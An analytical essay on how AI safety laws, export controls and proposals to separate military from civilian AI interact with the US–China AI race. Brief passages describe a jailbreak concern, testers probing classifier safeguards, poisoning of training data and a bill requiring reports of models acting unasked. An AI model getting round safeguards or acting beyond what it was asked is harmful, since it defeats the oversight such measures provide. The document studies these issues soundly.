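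In April, a few weeks after the designation, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, the department's electronic intelligence agency, had begun deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited these reports as a reason to doubt that the government considered Anthropic dangerous. The reports also suggest that models are not fully interchangeable. Officials could replace Claude for sorting and summarizing intelligence, but at least one agency seems to have wanted Mythos despite the ban.

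Michael concluded that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, since a supplier can fall behind its competitors even without a dispute. Military officials had reached a similar conclusion about rockets, and the Air Force responded to the Shuttle's problems by buying its own expendable rockets. The department, by contrast, replaced Claude with other companies' commercial models rather than building a frontier model itself. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity, especially its control over the data that military AI relies on, but they would still buy some commercial technology.

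### Private terms and public law

The dispute supports the premise that the commercial model is itself the product on which the AI race depends. Hegseth described AI as a race in which speed wins, and he planned to compete using the same models that companies sell to the public. When he lost confidence in one supplier, he had no government model to use instead.

It also suggests that no single developer is indispensable, at least for most tasks. If a safety law stopped one company from releasing a model, the military could turn to that company's competitors, as it did in 2026. The military would not have that option if a law slowed all American developers equally. The effect on the military would then depend on how long the delay lasted and whether the law allowed the government early access.

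The department's anger at Anthropic is weak evidence that the military would refuse to obey a law on AI. Its stated objection was to a private company limiting what the military could do, and its demand for "all lawful uses" left room for legal limits. If Congress banned a particular use of AI, that use would no longer be lawful, so the department's preferred contract would not permit it. Hegseth's new board could not waive the ban.

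The department seems more likely to oppose such a law before it passes, at least if the law would slow down new models. Hegseth had told his staff to treat delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably behave as their developers and users intend. A required safety review before release would conflict with that instruction, even if it gave the military more reliable models. The Space Force, by contrast, stopped its own Vulcan launches in 2026 when it doubted the rocket. Soldiers have similar reasons to want AI that works, and Anthropic unsuccessfully used that argument to defend its restriction on autonomous weapons.

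### China's arrangement

GovCIO Media & Research describes Hegseth's memorandum as partly a response to China's military buildup, although he does not name China in it. China's government promotes "military-civil fusion," a policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian organizations and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work, so a company there would be much less able to refuse the government than Anthropic was.

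Chinese military purchasing notices have mentioned models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer that lets anyone download their weights. An army can run and adapt such a model without asking the developer, though it still depends on someone to train the next one. The notices are evidence of interest, but they do not show how widely the Chinese military uses commercial models or whether it has comparable models of its own.

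## AI laws and security controls, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's restrictions on military use were terms in a contract. Governments were also passing laws on AI, but many of these laws exclude military work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds such exclusions across its sample. It also notes that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether an army exempt from these laws has secret rules or none.

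### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. An AI system is a working product, such as a tool that screens job applicants. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that companies can build into many systems.

Article 2(3) of the *EU AI Act* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as an organization or person sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exemption covers armies and companies alike, whether or not the system has been modified. It depends on the system's purpose, whereas American reactor law exempts weapons plants largely by naming their owner.

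The word "exclusively" might seem to rule out any product that also has civilian customers. The Commission's original proposal could be read that way, since it exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes," as quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). In the final version, the words "in so far" apply the test to each sale or use, so the same system can be exempt for one customer and covered for another. The Act's preamble explains how this works in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*:

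| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company supplies a system only for military use | No |
| A company sells one system to both an army and the police | Yes, and the company must comply, but the army's own use stays exempt |
| An army uses a system that a company sold for civilian purposes | Not to the army's use |
| An army's system goes to disaster relief, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it for relief must make sure it complies |

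The rule for mixed sales stops a company from exempting a civilian product from the law by selling it to one military customer.

The European Commission's web page *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defense or national security purposes. That is narrower than the Act's exemption, which can also cover an army's use of a product designed for ordinary office work. The Act's wording takes precedence over the web page.

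The boundary is less clear for intelligence and policing. The Act excludes national security but covers public security, which includes most police work. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, according to an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that some European companies sell AI to both armies and police forces. If a military system moves into police work, the Act begins to apply, but a regulator can enforce it only after learning of the move.

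### Duties on the model itself

The EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses, Article 2(3), mentions only AI systems, while its exclusions for scientific research and for work before release mention both systems and models. The natural reading is that the developer of a general-purpose model keeps its duties under the Act even if one of its customers is an army. Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security. A government could therefore still argue that a model built only for its forces is outside the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

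According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk," meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

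The Act does not apply to research and development before release. But the Commission's guidelines start a developer's duties at the beginning of a model's main training run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). In practice, a company that never releases a model may have no duties, but one that plans to release it has to keep records and assess risks from the start of that run. The law therefore affects training, even though later military use is exempt.

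### The Council of Europe, California and New York

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has a broader exclusion in its AI treaty. Article 3 of the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) excludes matters of national defense. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

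The treaty's defense exclusion follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute, according to the European Commission (2025), so it is not a judgment about military AI. It matters less to a model developer than the EU's exclusion does, because the treaty lets each state decide how to deal with private companies.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no general exemption for defense work. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives way to national security in several narrower places:

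- Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government."
- Developers may remove information from published documents to protect national security. They must explain each removal as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.
- The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency.

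The contract clause could become the largest exception. If a Defense Department contract forbids a disclosure that California requires, the contract takes precedence. The department can therefore partly determine the size of the exception through the terms it writes, although the word "strictly" suggests that inconvenience alone would not trigger it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also places its duties on large developers. Neither state could regulate the armed forces directly without Congress's consent, as Ohio learned when it tried to fine DOE over the Fernald plant. A law on developers partly avoids this limit because it regulates the military's suppliers.

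### One model for the public and a defense ministry

Suppose a California company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it to the public in Europe and the United States. The company then uses another 3 × 10^24 operations, 1% of the original amount, to fine-tune a copy for an EU country's defense ministry. The company's revenue is above California's threshold, and the model is not open-source.

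| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Notify the Commission, document the training, assess and reduce risks, protect the model | Follow the published risk plan, which covers the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's own use of the model |
| Public product | Inform companies that build on the model, publish a summary of the training content, report serious incidents | Publish a report by the day of release, report critical safety incidents |
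| Military version | The ministry's system is exempt, but the company's duties for the underlying model continue | The same duties apply if the version counts as "substantially modified," with removals for American national security |

The entry for the military version under EU law is the least certain. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines always treat a model fine-tuned by its original developer as the same model. The company would therefore not have to start compliance again for the ministry's version, but its duty to keep documentation up to date might extend to the military fine-tuning. The ministry would probably object to EU officials reading about that work, and could cite the Act's protection of national security powers.

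The answer changes if the ministry or its contractor does the fine-tuning. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing:

(1/3) × 3 × 10^26 = 10^26 operations

The ministry's version needs only 3% of that amount. California would not count the contractor as a frontier developer either, because it used far fewer than 10^26 operations itself. Moving the fine-tuning to the customer therefore puts the military work outside both laws, though they still cover the original training.

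The exclusion for lawful government activity and the contract clause in California's law cover only the U.S. federal government. A contract with the Defense Department could therefore override some of the company's duties for the military version, but a contract with a foreign ministry could not.

Neither law requires the company to get permission before it trains or releases the model. The ministry would therefore usually face little delay, since the company would do most of the paperwork and testing for the public version anyway. But the law's effects on the original training would carry over to the military version. If the company left out some data to comply with European copyright law, for example, the ministry's model would lack that data too.

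The ministry could also lose future versions of the model, because its exemption would not oblige anyone to keep making it. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and a company might decide not to sell its best model in Europe.

### How civilian rules can affect defense

Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, argued that exemptions would not isolate the military from civilian AI law. She wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with funding from PrimerAI, a company that sells AI to defense and intelligence agencies. She calls the boundaries of the exemptions "porous" at best, and describes several ways that civilian rules could affect military work:

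- Suppliers: rules on general-purpose AI could change which tools exist for the military to buy. Competition law could also change which companies are left to sell them.
- Data: privacy and copyright rules could limit what developers train on, and limits on moving data across borders could make joint work with allies harder.
- Liability: the law of armed conflict covers AI in military operations, but civilian courts could decide who is responsible when something goes wrong elsewhere.
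- Registration: a public list of models could show an adversary which commercial products a military tool depends on.
- Standards: the military could save money by adopting civilian standards and testing tools.

The defense ministry example supports her argument about suppliers and data, because the exempt version is built on the regulated training. Employees may also connect the civilian and military versions. California protects staff who handle serious safety incidents if they report certain dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The law has no exception for staff who work on a military version, although federal secrecy law would still restrict what they disclose.

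It is harder to show that these effects are large. Cheverton wrote in June 2025, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began and before California passed SB 53, so most of her claims are about what could happen. The clearest disruptions in 2026, the ban on Claude in defense systems and an export order in June, came from the federal government. By comparison, the EU and California laws mostly require documents, tests and reports.

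Ordinary business concerns have also added to the pressure to relax civilian rules. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, and the opening recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. These problems affect companies with and without military customers.

Her point about standards also shows that the connection can help the military. Early weapons plants borrowed safety practices from the chemical industry, and the FAA borrowed its first casualty limit from the Air Force. A well-designed civilian test could likewise save the military from inventing its own.

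Cheverton is therefore right that rules on development can still affect the military when military use is exempt. But her prediction that relying on exemptions will be "ineffective at best" goes further than the evidence. The effect depends on what the civilian rules require, and a duty to publish a safety plan might barely affect the military.

### Early access and the export order of June 12

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety in 2026, but the federal government had begun to intervene in commercial releases on security grounds. In early June the White House published an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before anyone else outside the company. This access can last up to 30 days before release, according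 to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

A classified threshold determines which models the framework covers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which openly gives officials the power to request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI accepts that a government may have good reason to examine a model before release, but objects that outsiders cannot see which models qualify or why.

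On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as its restricted Mythos models. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States." The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The restriction was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American users, so it shut down both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts.

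The government was worried about a "jailbreak," a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. According to an article by Michael Cody in Foreign Policy In Focus, Anthropic described the jailbreak as asking the model to read computer code and fix the flaws. Security teams do this every day, but an attacker can use the same skill to find a way into someone else's system. The government lifted the controls on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

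Cody argues that the order achieved little because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. His argument is strong but incomplete, because an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded more often in the same test. A government could reasonably restrict the more capable model first, even if a weaker one is also dangerous.

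Any advantage from such a restriction may not last. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish within days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in British and American government tests, Kimi K3 completed a similar simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Foreigners whom American export controls bar from using a US model can still download a Chinese one.

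### Whether the controls amount to licensing

OpenAI first gave its next model, GPT-5.6, a limited release at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis describes this release, the executive order and the action against Anthropic as together forming a licensing system in practice. The government says the framework is voluntary, and the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Outsiders have little evidence for judging the dispute. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework operates.

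The June 12 order did require a license in the narrow sense. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic needed one before providing either model to any foreign person. A developer that cannot check its users' nationality would need that license to offer the model to anyone, so an export license can work much like a license to release the product.

But Anthropic had released Fable 5 without needing permission, and the government stepped in afterward. This shows that officials could stop a release, but it doesn't show that every company had to ask first. Other developers now have a strong reason to ask anyway, because they would lose money and customers if they suddenly had to withdraw a model. RUSI similarly writes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded."

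"Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of how the government treats models it considers dangerous, though only a few cases support it. Reactor licensing has published standards and public hearings, whereas the threshold for AI models is secret and the public has no comparable way to take part.

### A Senate bill on the military's suppliers

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would set reporting rules for companies that sell frontier AI to the military. The bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the Defense Department, subject to other conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

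The companies would have to report who can access their model weights, past failures of their safeguards, and any worrying behavior by a model, such as taking actions nobody asked for. They would confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior once they found it to be material. California generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

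The reports would cover much more than military work, because these companies sell closely related models to the public. A flaw in the commercial model's safeguards could also affect the military version, so the Defense Department would learn about both versions. A company could avoid the rules by giving up large defense contracts.

In defending the bill, Banks emphasizes stopping adversaries from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails." Their cooperation suggests that some politicians in both parties will accept binding rules on work critical to the AI race if they think the rules will make that work more secure.

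It is still only a proposal, and it would not make anyone delay a release. It resembles the safety clauses in the AEC's contracts more than independent regulation, because the department would write the rules for its own suppliers and receive their reports. Officials under orders to deploy new models within 30 days might be slow to act on bad news.

### Security limits on the civilian product

Congress put safety rules on civilian nuclear reactors but not on weapons plants. In 2026, commercial AI had to meet safety laws in Europe and California and could also face US federal security controls. The EU law exempted the military, and the US controls gave the federal government earlier access to models while cutting off other users.

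The contrast is weaker at the start of the nuclear age, when Congress restricted civilian atomic work through the 1946 Act, partly to protect weapons secrets. The June 2026 order is closer to that Act than to the later licensing system, because the government restricted a civilian product over fears of how an adversary could use it.

But there was no private nuclear power industry to interrupt in 1946, whereas Anthropic's models already had many users. The restriction disrupted those users immediately, which may help explain why it lasted only 19 days. A government can restrict a widely used commercial product in an emergency, but customers and allies will press it to lift the restriction.

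The order also weakens the claim that the United States cannot risk any delay in the race with China. The administration used that argument to push for faster military adoption, yet it took two of the country's most advanced models off the market for almost three weeks. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act automatically requires such a pause. However, officials chose the timing of this one, could keep their own access to the models and could end the restriction whenever they wanted. They might be much less willing to accept the same delay from a safety regulator they did not control.

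## Ways to separate military from civilian AI, and the case that rules need no separation

The armed forces would have less reason to oppose a safety regulator if they did not get their AI from the companies it regulated. Several writers have proposed ways to separate military from civilian AI, mostly for other reasons, such as security or control over suppliers. All of these proposals face the same difficulty, which is that nobody has found a part of a general-purpose model that is useful only for war.

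### The missing weapons mode

Klyman and Piliero write that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that a tool that writes a company's mass emails could write disinformation just as easily. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that one model can do legal work, phishing and protein design on the same day "with no inspectable change in inventory." They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing this example.

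Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, applied Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to each stage of AI development. In 2024 he rated how easily an outsider could tell civilian from military work:

| What the outsider examines | Distinguishability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low |
| Training data | Low |
| Chips and data centers | Low to medium |
| Software built around the model | Medium |
| Military hardware that uses the model | High |

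These ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the order is plausible. A company can adapt a customer-support model to analyze intelligence with some fine-tuning, while a missile launcher has few civilian uses. Hickey's example of a recognizable system is Aegis, an American missile defense system that works against short- and medium-range missiles and does little else. He notes that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not stop Russian missiles. An observer could infer much less from the deployment of a general model.

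Counting chips does not solve the problem either. Daley considers large training runs the best thing to monitor for now, but developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run by letting it reason for longer when it answers.

Most of this work is about rival states monitoring each other. A government can question its own companies and order them to run separate military and civilian programs, so telling the two kinds of AI apart at home is easier than keeping military AI competitive on its own. The test for each proposal is whether race-critical work could advance without the civilian sector's money, staff, chips and training runs. If it could, Congress could exempt that work and regulate everything else as strictly as it liked.

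### Models built only for the military

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. Their main concern is intelligence, surveillance and targeting. One reason is that commercial models learn from personal data, so an adversary could use the same models, or extract data from them, to find and target people. The other is that the military cannot trace everything that went into a commercial model, although armed forces normally require suppliers of critical systems to document every component. Attackers can plant harmful examples in the web pages that developers collect, or corrupt the work of the people who rate a model's answers. The Navy's chief information officer has called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases."

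A military model that met this standard would need documented data, vetted workers and its own training run. Data would probably be the hardest requirement, because general models get much of their ability from enormous amounts of web text that nobody can fully trace. A military developer would have to give up much of that text or accept some of the same risk. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build such a model without commercial sources. They concede that it would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data by studying its output.

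The military can, however, train smaller models for a single task, such as recognizing vehicles in aerial photographs, with its own images and contractors. Khlaaf and colleagues think such models do their jobs better than general ones. These models pass the test, but they need far less computing than the thresholds in the EU and California laws, so frontier rules would not affect them anyway. In his strategy, Hegseth treats the newest general models as the ones that matter in the race, and insulating those would mean repeating the most expensive work in the industry.

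### A classified track

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) predicts a "permanent divergence" between commercial AI and a secret national security track. He compares the split to the government's classified networks, which run separately from the public internet. The secret track would need intelligence data that no company has, staff with security clearances, and computers with no outside connection.

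It would also need models, and Grogan expects these to come from companies that publish their weights. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. An agency can download such a model, fine-tune it on secret data and run it indefinitely without the developer's permission. Using one would have avoided the dispute over Anthropic's terms.

This frees the military from a company's terms, but the military still needs a company to train the next model and publish its weights. A law on training would affect that model before any agency downloaded it, and a law against publishing dangerous weights could cut off the supply unless it let companies deliver them privately to the government.

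Grogan would reply that this dependence matters little, because open models have caught up with closed ones and large training runs no longer give a lasting advantage. The evidence since he wrote in March 2026 mostly weighs against this. In the British and American government tests that July, the open model Kimi K3 succeeded far less often at a simulated cyberattack than the best closed models. When the Defense Department gave up Claude, it turned to other companies' newest commercial models.

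His example of SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, also does not fit a divergence well. The purchase put a frontier model, military launch contracts and a consumer social network into one company. Grogan himself writes that the boundary there is "dissolving further." He also predicts that the most important AI work of the next decade will happen in secret, a prediction outsiders cannot check.

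### A government or allied project

The closest equivalent to the AEC would be a government project that trained frontier models itself. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares three ways of organizing frontier development: private companies, a national project, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranks the allied partnership first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Private development ranks first only on feasibility, and a national project only on security. The rankings are his own judgments, and he says experts have not reached a consensus.

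Belfield estimates that by 2030 a developer might carry out a training run of 10^29 operations. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter program, which he says cost $400 billion to develop and had notorious overruns. Spread over five years, $400 billion would be $80 billion a year, or about 8% of an American defense budget of $1 trillion. The government could therefore pay for such a project without commercial revenue if Congress were willing.

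The project would need more than money to be independent, because the best chips come from a few companies that also supply commercial developers, and most of the people who know how to train frontier models work for those developers. Belfield would therefore bring the companies in as partners and, in a late phase, end the government's dependence on the civilian frontier by absorbing the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.

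Of all the proposals, this one would do the most to keep the race from influencing civilian rules. If all frontier training took place inside the project, Congress could license private models without slowing frontier work. But the public would have to use older models or whatever the project chose to release. Governments would also be both running the most dangerous work and overseeing its safety, as the AEC and DOE did at the weapons plants. If private companies kept training frontier models, they would compete with the project for chips and staff, and the armed forces might find that the companies' models were better.

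### Two versions of one model

Anthropic already separates users without developing a separate model for each group. When it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, and AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If a request seemed to involve hacking, most biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5, an older and weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5 had the hacking safeguards removed and went to a small group of security specialists, in collaboration with the US government.

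Most users can't notice the difference. According to the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch, and in those sessions the two versions performed effectively the same. Their successors also perform similarly outside the restricted areas. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for fewer restrictions.

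This arrangement costs far less than a second training run, and a law could require strong safeguards on the public version while letting vetted agencies use the other. But the safeguards have to work. Outside testers found no universal way around them in more than 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

The proposal fails the test of independence because both versions depend on the same training run, staff and company revenue. A problem with the underlying model could stop both, much as the loss of one Shuttle grounded both military and civilian missions. The June export order named both versions, and both went offline.

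### Removing dangerous knowledge during training

Another approach is to keep certain knowledge out of the public model. This matters most for models with published weights, because users can remove refusals by fine-tuning but would have to train the model on any knowledge it lacks.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed documents related to biological weapons from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

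Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that labeling is expensive at scale, and that larger models may learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. It proposes steering the unwanted knowledge into one set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters afterward. In a test where some labels were wrong, this method removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia and damaged its other knowledge less than filtering did.

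In the newest study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, which stood in for hazardous material, and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

A related method could produce civilian and government versions in one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), researchers directed what the model learned from certain data into separate modules, which a developer can include for some users and leave out for others. They still call separately trained models the "gold standard." A developer cannot easily add the separation later. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), researchers attached private modules to a finished model, but these hold only what the model learns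 afterward, and the public part keeps everything it already knew. The method in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) aims to put public and private abilities into a single set of weights, so that the developer has no extra modules to distribute.

These experiments used small models. The largest whose size is reported has 14 billion parameters (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026, *Mark, Don't Erase*), while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A deeper problem, according to Lee and colleagues, is that dangerous and harmless expertise share the same vocabulary and concepts. They left the knowledge in the model and trained it to refuse dangerous questions unless a special marker was present. The model answered only about 18% of the dangerous questions correctly and kept 93% of its original score on a general knowledge test. But the knowledge is still in the weights, so this method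 is better suited to models that the developer hosts than to models that anyone can download.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of models is a limited way to separate military from civilian AI, mainly because that knowledge differs from what makes a model useful to armed forces. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so its armed forces would lose little if a law kept bioweapons knowledge out of every model. They want models that can write software, find flaws in it, analyze images and plan. Businesses want the same abilities, so a developer could not remove them from the civilian version without ruining the product.

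### Separate data centers

The military already runs some models on its own systems, which costs little compared with training them. Some of its chips also differ from civilian ones. Hickey notes that field equipment needs durable and secure chips more than fast ones, so it can use older designs. But intelligence analysis and military research can use the same chips as any business.

Separate sites would make civilian inspection easier. Daley explains that an inspector checking a training run in a shared data center might need to see how many chips there are, how they connect and what they are running, and could learn about military work in the process. If the military did its fine-tuning elsewhere, a civilian inspector could examine the commercial site without seeing military secrets.

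Training the main model at a separate site would cost as much as a government project, and the military would still have to buy its chips from the same suppliers. Designating a commercial data center as a defense facility, as the May 2025 order on nuclear energy envisaged, would not separate military from civilian AI, because the center would still be training models for the public.

The proposals that keep the military at the frontier therefore share the civilian training run or, for a government project, take it over. This supports the premise that the race depends on the commercial model. If so, rules would endanger the race only if they are expensive.

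### What cheap rules would cost

Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* contains the best-known attempt to put numbers on that expense. He wrote it in 2025 about laws such as California's SB 53. His estimate has four steps:

1. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years.
2. Two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work.
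3. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1%.
4. Later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.

If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction c, the same budget buys 1/(1 + c) as much computing. A tenfold lead therefore becomes 10/(1 + c), which for 2% is the 9.8 that Alexander gives. He does not convert this into time, but his first step allows it. If a tenfold difference is worth T months, and each further tenfold difference is worth the same again, then:

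time lost = T × log₁₀(1 + c)

With T between 12 and 24 months, the results are:

| Rise in training cost | Tenfold lead becomes | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 25% | 8.0 | 5 to 10 weeks |
| 100% | 5.0 | 4 to 7 months |

Alexander considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such burdens. Together, these would double the cost of training, as in the last row, and he accepts that this could decide a close race.

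The 25% row comes from a different guess about training costs. Belfield had forecast that a training run of the GPT-6 generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, though he counted the data center separately. Alexander's 1% of $25 billion is $250 million, which, if fixed, would be 2.5% of a $10 billion run and 25% of a $1 billion run. Alexander's percentage is therefore less certain than it looks, but even the highest figure would use up only about a tenth of the American lead.

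Export policy could matter much more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing more chip sales to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, a fall from ten to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. The comparison is rough because the projections cover chips added in one year rather than the total stock. But it weakens the position of people who say safety rules threaten America's lead while supporting chip exports.

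He also argues that safety rules might help the United States. Better security for model weights would make them harder for China to steal, chip tracking would make smuggling harder, and passing a modest law now might keep lawmakers from passing one in a panic after a disaster. The argument about theft is the strongest, because a stolen model would erase much of the US lead at once. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. But SB 53 only requires companies to describe and follow their own security practices, so how much it improves security depends on what they choose to commit to.

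### Objections to the estimate

Rules tend to grow, as when reactor permit reviews became much longer in the late 1960s without any new licensing act. Hatz describes proposals to apply "affirmative safety," a principle from nuclear regulation, to AI. Developers would have to show that risks are below a set limit. Nobody yet knows how to prove that for a frontier model, so such a rule could cost far more than the 1% Alexander estimates. He accepts that future rules might slow the United States substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. His estimate supports the laws he examined but does not settle the case for stricter ones.

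Dodge and Hochberg object that regulation hurts the country that is ahead, because the United States obeys its rules while China evades them. They are writing about treaties, but a domestic law has the same lopsided effect, since it does not apply to China at all. This shows that the burden falls on the United States, but not how large it is. If the current laws cause a delay of a few days, the objection has little force against them.

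A third objection is that the race may not depend on who has the best model. Alexander himself thinks China is most likely to win on applications, by putting slightly weaker models into factories, drones and public services sooner. He therefore worries less about safety laws than about laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. The cost of these assessments falls on thousands of small organizations, and a lead in computing power does not offset it.

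### Delay when AI speeds up research

The estimate is weakest on delay. The people Alexander consulted included delay in their 1%, but a percentage of training costs is a poor measure of lost time if AI is accelerating AI research. Anthropic already recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, such as testing which changes improve a model. A company that has to wait for its new model may lose the research the model would have done in that time.

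Suppose a rule imposes a three-month delay. The effect on the American lead depends on what has to wait and how fast the rival is moving. The table measures the loss in months of research at today's pace:

| What has to wait | Rival at today's pace | Rival twice as fast | Rival five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier development | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| The company's own use of its new model, while other work continues at today's pace | 0 | 3 | 12 |
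| Public release only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the company uses the new model internally and so keeps up with its rival. A full stop removes an eighth to a quarter of a 12-to-24-month lead in the first column, and could remove all of it in the last. The company also forgoes what it would have added to its lead. If its research were running at five times today's pace while the rival's ran at today's pace, three months without a stop would have added 12 months.

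The frightening figures hold only if a rival is behind in models and chips but still gets a large boost from AI. That could happen if it stole the leader's model or copied its methods. Alexander believes most advances spread quickly between the two countries. If so, faster research gives the leader a shorter-lived advantage, a delay does it less harm, and security matters more than speed.

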